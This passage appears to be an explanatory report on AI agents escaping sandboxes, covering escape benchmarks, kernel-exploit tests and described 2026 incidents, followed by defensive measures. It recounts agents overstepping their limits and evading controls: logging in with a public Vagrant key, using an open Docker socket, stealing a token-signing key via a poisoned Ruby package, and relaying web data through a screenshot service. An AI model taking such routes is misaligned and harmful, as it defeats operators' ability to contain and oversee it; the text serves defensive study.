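While building the benchmark, the researchers found four unintended ways out. Two were the default logins mentioned earlier, from Vagrant, a tool for setting up virtual machines. One model tried common user names and passwords until "vagrant" worked for both. Another recalled that Vagrant's standard private key is public, downloaded it from GitHub and used it to log in to the host. A setting had stopped Vagrant from replacing this key with a unique one.

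In the other two cases, models exploited an easier kernel flaw than the planted one. The researchers turned off password logins, let Vagrant replace the key, and removed a kernel feature and a capability. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* acknowledges that even security-conscious teams leave gaps in the containers they design.

The researchers had told these models to look for a way out, but in a 2024 test at OpenAI, a model found one without that instruction. OpenAI's *o1 system card* describes a hacking exercise in which an early version of o1-preview, without its final safety measures, had to break into a program in another container. A bug had stopped that container from starting. The model scanned the network for it and found a Docker interface on the host that a misconfiguration had left open.

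The model listed the host's containers and tried to repair the broken one. When that failed, it used Docker to start a new copy that would print the hidden text, then read the text from the log. OpenAI's infrastructure stayed secure because it didn't rely on Docker or the virtual machine for protection. OpenAI considered the behaviour benign troubleshooting, but noted that the model had gathered extra resources when its goal proved impossible.

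o1-preview was a poor hacker by later standards. Even with twelve attempts at each exercise, it solved only about 7% of those at professional level. An open Docker interface required so little skill that this didn't matter.

SandboxEscapeBench can't show how often agents would try to escape on their own. It also provides little evidence about well-maintained systems, because the researchers planted every weakness and nobody was watching for suspicious commands. A low score doesn't always mean a lack of skill. GPT-5.2 escaped in 27% of attempts, compared with about half for the older GPT-5, but in 92% of its failed attempts it stopped before using up its budget.

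### Kernel flaws without a ready-made exploit

The security flaws in SandboxEscapeBench's tasks have public exploits that a model may have memorized during training. Two other benchmarks test whether agents can build an exploit themselves.

*Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on known kernel flaws, giving them a description of each flaw and the patch that fixed it. Each task required the agent to achieve one specific effect, such as learning a secret memory address or overwriting a chosen piece of memory. An attacker would usually have to combine several such effects to escape. The best agent, Claude Code running Opus 4.6, succeeded in 14 of 25 Linux tasks and 1 of 20 Windows tasks. With an example attack program to start from, it succeeded in 23 Linux tasks and 8 Windows tasks. Agents that failed could often crash the kernel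 but couldn't control what it did.

Anthropic reports a similar gap for V8, the engine that runs websites' code in Chrome. Every model it tested could trigger known flaws in V8, but only Opus 4.6 and later models made progress towards exploiting them.

Repeated attempts help a great deal. Over five extra runs with the example programs, GPT-5.4 solved an average of 41% of the Linux tasks per run, but it solved 21 of the 25 (84%) at least once. An agent that can retry unnoticed is therefore more dangerous than you would expect from its average score.

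ExploitGym, the test that OpenAI's agents were taking in July, requires a complete attack. In each of its 193 kernel tasks, the agent starts with an input that triggers a flaw and has to escape a restricted process by taking control of a virtual machine's kernel. In *ExploitGym*, Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) gave each model one attempt of up to two hours per task. GPT-5.5 solved 22 kernel tasks, Mythos Preview solved 12, and no other model solved more than one.

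The researchers got these results with two standard defences turned off, one that loads the kernel at a random memory address and one that restricts user namespaces. When they turned both on and repeated the solved tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 8 and Mythos Preview in 3. At least one of these defences is an ordinary setting, so configuration can affect whether an agent can exploit a software flaw.

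Mythos Preview's score of 6% (12 of 193) is far below its 74% on known flaws in SandboxEscapeBench, partly because ExploitGym is stricter. Its judges reject an attack that copies a public exploit or uses a different flaw from the assigned one. Across all 898 tasks, Mythos Preview retrieved the hidden text in 226 but got credit for only 157. Some tasks may also be impossible, and two hours was too short for many attempts. A sandbox failure matters whichever flaw the agent used, so the stricter score may understate the risk.

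The researchers had also turned off the companies' safety filters. With OpenAI's standard filters on, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards an exploit, so the scores measure what the models can do with the filters off, rather than what an ordinary customer could get them to do.

### Virtual machines and unknown flaws

Evidence on virtual machines comes from individual cases, and the results changed quickly during 2026. In April, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that the model had found an unknown flaw in the software that runs virtual machines in a live product. Code inside the virtual machine could use the flaw to corrupt the host program's memory and easily crash the host, but the model couldn't turn it into a working escape.

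Three weeks later, Ryan A.'s *QEMU and UTM Escape* (2026) presented an exploit that did escape a virtual machine. The exploit came from a project at the security company Calif that pairs AI models with human experts, so a model working alone might not have produced it.

By August, an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber needed very little help. In the Trail of Bits test described earlier, it worked alone for hours, abandoned approaches that failed, and read research papers and source code. The tester mainly restarted the computer when it froze. For its first escape, the agent wrote its own exploit for the known kernel flaw, according to SC Media's *AI agent repeatedly escapes virtual machine in security test*. The tester's updates made escape harder but didn't prevent it. The third escape combined three zero-days with a kernel flaw whose fix hadn't yet reached the tester's Linux distribution.

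The search that found the Vercel flaw described earlier also used automation. In August 2026, Vercel offered prizes totalling $1 million to researchers who could break out of its sandboxes. Yibelo writes in *PwnEscape* that his company's experimental research system helped find the kernel flaw within three days, and that the team found no misconfigurations in the sandbox. His company sells security tests, and people worked alongside the system, so this is weaker evidence of what a model can do alone.

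These four cases show that careful configuration no longer guarantees that a virtual machine will contain an agent. None of them provides a success rate, so they don't show how much harder it is to escape from a virtual machine than from a container.

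## What would prevent most isolation failures around AI agents?

Even if misconfigurations cause most isolation failures, correcting them would prevent most failures only if attackers who lose an easy route rarely find another. Criminals who scan the internet for open ports can move on to the next victim, but the agents that escaped OpenAI's test environment in July 2026 kept looking until they found another way out.

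### Does correct configuration give most of the safety?

Nobody has measured misconfiguration's share of isolation failures, so the argument is based on a guess about that share. Most of the known cases also involve people running scripts, and AI agents may behave differently.

The argument also depends on operators being able to get settings right and keep them right. In Krieger's tests, even the best scanner covered only about half of the security recommendations for Kubernetes. A large security effort can also miss a whole area. In April 2026 Anthropic began a company-wide project to strengthen its defences and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. The company later admitted that the project had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by other companies, which is where the open network at Irregular went unnoticed.

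Even perfect settings prevent a failure only if the attacker then gives up or fails. Someone who can't use a mounted Docker socket may use a kernel flaw instead. Let m be the share of failures that come from misconfiguration, and let s be the fraction of those attackers who would have succeeded some other way. If operators correct every bad setting, the failures that remain, as a share of the original number, are:

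(1 − m) + m × s

The first term covers failures that never depended on a bad setting, and the second covers those where attackers switch to another route. Suppose, for illustration, that m is 0.8. If s is 0.1, the remaining share is 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28, so correct configuration prevents 72% of failures. If s is 0.7, the remaining share is 0.2 + 0.56 = 0.76, so correct configuration prevents only 24%.

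If m is 0.8, correct configuration prevents at least half of all failures only when s is 0.375 or lower. If m is below 0.5, it prevents fewer than half even when nobody switches.

### How often do attackers find another way?

For automated crime against a single victim, s is probably low. Malware such as Kinsing scans for one kind of mistake and skips machines without it. But the criminals may take over another machine instead, so one operator's success reduces the total by less. Google Cloud also suspects that safer defaults have pushed some attackers towards software flaws.

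OpenAI's records contain the clearest example of attackers switching routes. After OpenAI repaired its package server, Artifactory, three attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed on July 6, but agents were online again two days later. Agents obtained new access tokens on July 9 but failed to gain administrator rights with them. Four days later, they hid an attack in a Ruby package, ran their own commands on the server and stole the key that signs administrators' tokens.

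Those agents were unusually hard to stop because OpenAI had turned off some safeguards and hundreds of agents were sharing what they learned. Anthropic's internal tests point towards a lower s. Its automated monitors searched transcripts of recent evaluations and found that models had used various misconfigurations, but found no case of a model breaking through the company's own sandbox software to reach forbidden resources. However, many of those models may never have tried to get out, and the monitors could have missed something.

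Benchmarks test whether agents can escape when they try. In most of its attempts, Claude Mythos Preview escaped through known software flaws. But every test included an unpatched flaw, so such escapes should be less common on a well-maintained host.

An agent's instructions also affect whether it looks for another route. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that the instructions and surrounding software from its commercial products could make models more than a hundred times less likely to attack infrastructure outside their task. Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm that each task is solvable, because agents often look for other routes when a target is offline or a task is impossible.

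An operator can therefore reduce s by changing the agent's instructions and by closing the harder routes as well as the easy ones. Virtual machines and fast patching close the harder routes, and they also prevent some failures that involve no misconfiguration.

### Which measures stop which failures?

| Measure | What it stops | Main cost | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Docker socket or other host control interface in the sandbox | Takeover of the host by an ordinary request | Build and monitoring tools need a different design | Software flaws, network paths and stolen credentials |
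| Few credentials, all short-lived | Later use of stolen keys | A service has to issue and renew them, and long jobs can fail when one expires | Misuse while a credential still works |
| Blocked metadata service | Theft of the machine's cloud credentials | Programs that need cloud access must get credentials another way | Keys in files, settings and other services |
| Egress denied by default and tested from inside before each run | Accidental internet access and most uploads | Somebody has to maintain a list of approved destinations | Misuse of approved destinations and flaws in services the agent can reach |
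| Virtual machine beneath the container | Most container escapes, which end inside the virtual machine | Extra memory and start-up time, and more work to share graphics cards | Hypervisor flaws, network paths and stolen credentials |
| Fast patching | Known vulnerabilities | Restarts, testing and occasional breakage | Zero-days, late fixes and bad settings |
| Continuous checks of settings | Configuration drift | False alarms and staff time | Mistakes that the checks don't cover |
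| Independent layers | Failure of any single control | More systems to maintain and configure | A shared service or credential that bypasses several layers |

### What should stay out of the sandbox?

Pasquini and colleagues, who audited the 12 security agents, propose a design that treats the worker as hostile from the start. They argue that nobody can reliably prevent outsiders from manipulating a language model, so safety should depend on limiting what a manipulated model can reach.

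In this design, the worker has no Docker socket, host network access or secrets. The orchestrator keeps the keys in a separate container on a separate network, and makes any request that needs a key on the worker's behalf. The two containers share no folders. One channel carries commands and their output, and another copies finished files into an isolated directory, where a person or program can inspect them.

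The researchers would put each hacking tool that needs extra permissions in its own container, with only the permissions it needs. The model could choose from a limited set of options but couldn't run its own code there. For example, it couldn't use the script-running option in Nmap, a network scanner.

This design has more parts to build and secure, and a flaw in how the orchestrator handles the worker's output could still let an attacker through. The researchers also acknowledge that the design doesn't fully stop an attacker from using the worker against systems that the network rules let it reach, or from planting false information in the notes that some agents keep between jobs.

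Some of their advice seems too lax. They accept an ordinary container as the worker's sandbox and think it mostly doesn't matter whether programs in it run as root. But avoiding root would have helped against two of the three runc flaws announced in November 2025.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gives similar advice on credentials in interim guidance published on August 20, 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the NCSC recommends a separate identity for each agent and short-lived credentials where possible. It also advises organisations to count sessions that are already logged in, as well as keys, when they estimate how much damage an agent could do. The Wiz researchers' attack on Replicate used such a session.

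### Virtual machines and patches

The NCSC considers hypervisor isolation a bare minimum, according to Marchand and colleagues. It recommends putting a container inside the virtual machine to remove network access and other privileges that the code doesn't need. An attacker who escapes the container is still inside the virtual machine.

Both laboratories have moved in this direction. On July 20, OpenAI began requiring small virtual machines for all workloads in the research service where the incident occurred. Anthropic moved its high-risk internal cybersecurity tests to stronger isolation. It also has unreleased models try to break out of its virtualisation software so it can fix the weaknesses they find.

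But a virtual machine would not have closed the open network at Irregular, and the virtual machine around OpenAI's containers didn't stop agents from going online through the package server.

Patching matters because most flaws that attackers use are already public. Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities* cites NCSC figures showing that in 2025 more than 40,000 flaws received CVE numbers, about 400 newly exploited flaws entered CISA's catalogue, and around 40 of those were zero-days when attackers first used them.

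These figures don't show that fast patching would stop nine attacks in ten, because the catalogue counts flaws rather than attacks. An operator also can't know in advance which 400 of the 40,000 flaws will matter. Criminals sometimes exploit a new flaw within days, as they did with React, so an operator who patches once a month would often be too late.

### Closing the network and testing it from inside

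Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to deny internet access by default. The sandbox should connect only to the model's own service, and the tester should verify this before every evaluation.

Anthropic also wants the access keys for that service kept outside the sandbox. In the Claude Cowork leak, the files would not have reached the attacker's account if a program outside the sandbox had replaced the attacker's key with the user's on every request.

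The test has to run from other machines as well as the model's container. At Irregular, trying to open a website from the container would have exposed the problem in only four of the seven runs. The tester would also have had to check the exercise's target machines, and might still have missed the route that Mythos 5 opened with credentials it found.

OpenAI's environment would have passed such a test, because its controls blocked direct connections. Finding the indirect route required attacking the package server. Anthropic now asks testers to have the model examine the sandbox's settings for weaknesses and then try to escape. This should happen under close supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox.

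Prompts are an easier but weaker safeguard. Anthropic recommends telling a model that it *should not* access the internet, rather than that it *does not have* access, because the instruction still applies if the network turns out to be open. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), a government intelligence and cybersecurity agency, warns against relying on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards alone. ASD's *Securing AI testing environments* (November 2026) also recommends credentials that operators can quickly revoke.

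### How much network access do agents need?

The safest test environment is air-gapped, meaning it has no connection to outside networks. Alspach reports in *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* that cybersecurity experts think the most capable models may need such environments. Air-gapping suits a hacking exercise in which every target is a local machine.

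Many other jobs would suffer without network access. A coding agent often has to install software packages and read current documentation, which is why OpenAI's research containers had access to the package server. Some tests also need the real internet to be realistic. The UK AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 internet access and learned that the model would attack a real software project, which a fully sealed test might not have revealed.

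Blocking access can encourage an agent to look for a way out, as it did in the spreadsheet task at OpenAI in May. OpenAI found that this kind of probing was especially common during training when the expected tools or internet access weren't working. Putting the necessary files in the sandbox beforehand removes that incentive without opening the network.

If an agent needs more than a fixed set of files, the operator can let it read stored copies of web pages or connect to a short list of approved sites. The second option is riskier than it looks, because an approved site may run programs for its users. On May 26, agents with limited web access used leaked credentials to set up a relay program on Hugging Face, and five minutes later they used it to send a search request to Google.

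Limiting agents to fetching pages isn't a complete solution either. During the July intrusion, an agent put a small program inside a very long web address and asked a public screenshot service to open it. The service's browser ran the program, which requested data from other sites and displayed the responses on the page. The agent then read the data from the screenshot.

OpenAI's new rules bar high-risk workloads from direct or indirect internet access, except through a service that provides stored copies for specific jobs. Other research workloads can fetch live pages only with case-by-case approval. Anthropic still allows internet access in some outside tests of unreleased models, but first works with the tester to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that goes beyond its assigned task.

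### Separate layers and repeated checks

If two controls each fail once in ten attempts and their failures are independent, both will fail together only once in a hundred. If one mistake can disable both, the second control adds little. At OpenAI, the virtual machine and the network controls were separate layers, but Artifactory was a way around both.

ASD (2026) recommends several overlapping layers of protection for AI agents. OpenAI now restricts network access for high-risk workloads at the sandbox and at the surrounding cluster, and is adding controls to stop a compromised service from changing its own network limits. OpenAI has also removed Artifactory from the research container service and is isolating, restricting or replacing other services that agents can reach.

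Monitoring can limit the damage when these barriers fail. Anthropic built an automated classifier to monitor for escape attempts and unexpected internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. In June, OpenAI staff let a suspicious test continue, and the company's new rules make that harder. If the teams on call can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

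These changes delayed other work. Anthropic paused external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and stopped some higher-risk training for several weeks while it built a version of the classifier that wouldn't teach models to evade it. OpenAI didn't automatically restart its cybersecurity tests, even the lower-risk ones.

Settings that were safe when tested may not stay safe, so OpenAI is developing AI agents that repeatedly attack its research environments to check that the protections still hold. It is still moving from occasional to continuous assessments. Such checks help only if people act on the results. In a separate programme to find flawed training tasks, Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left the flawed tasks in use for longer.
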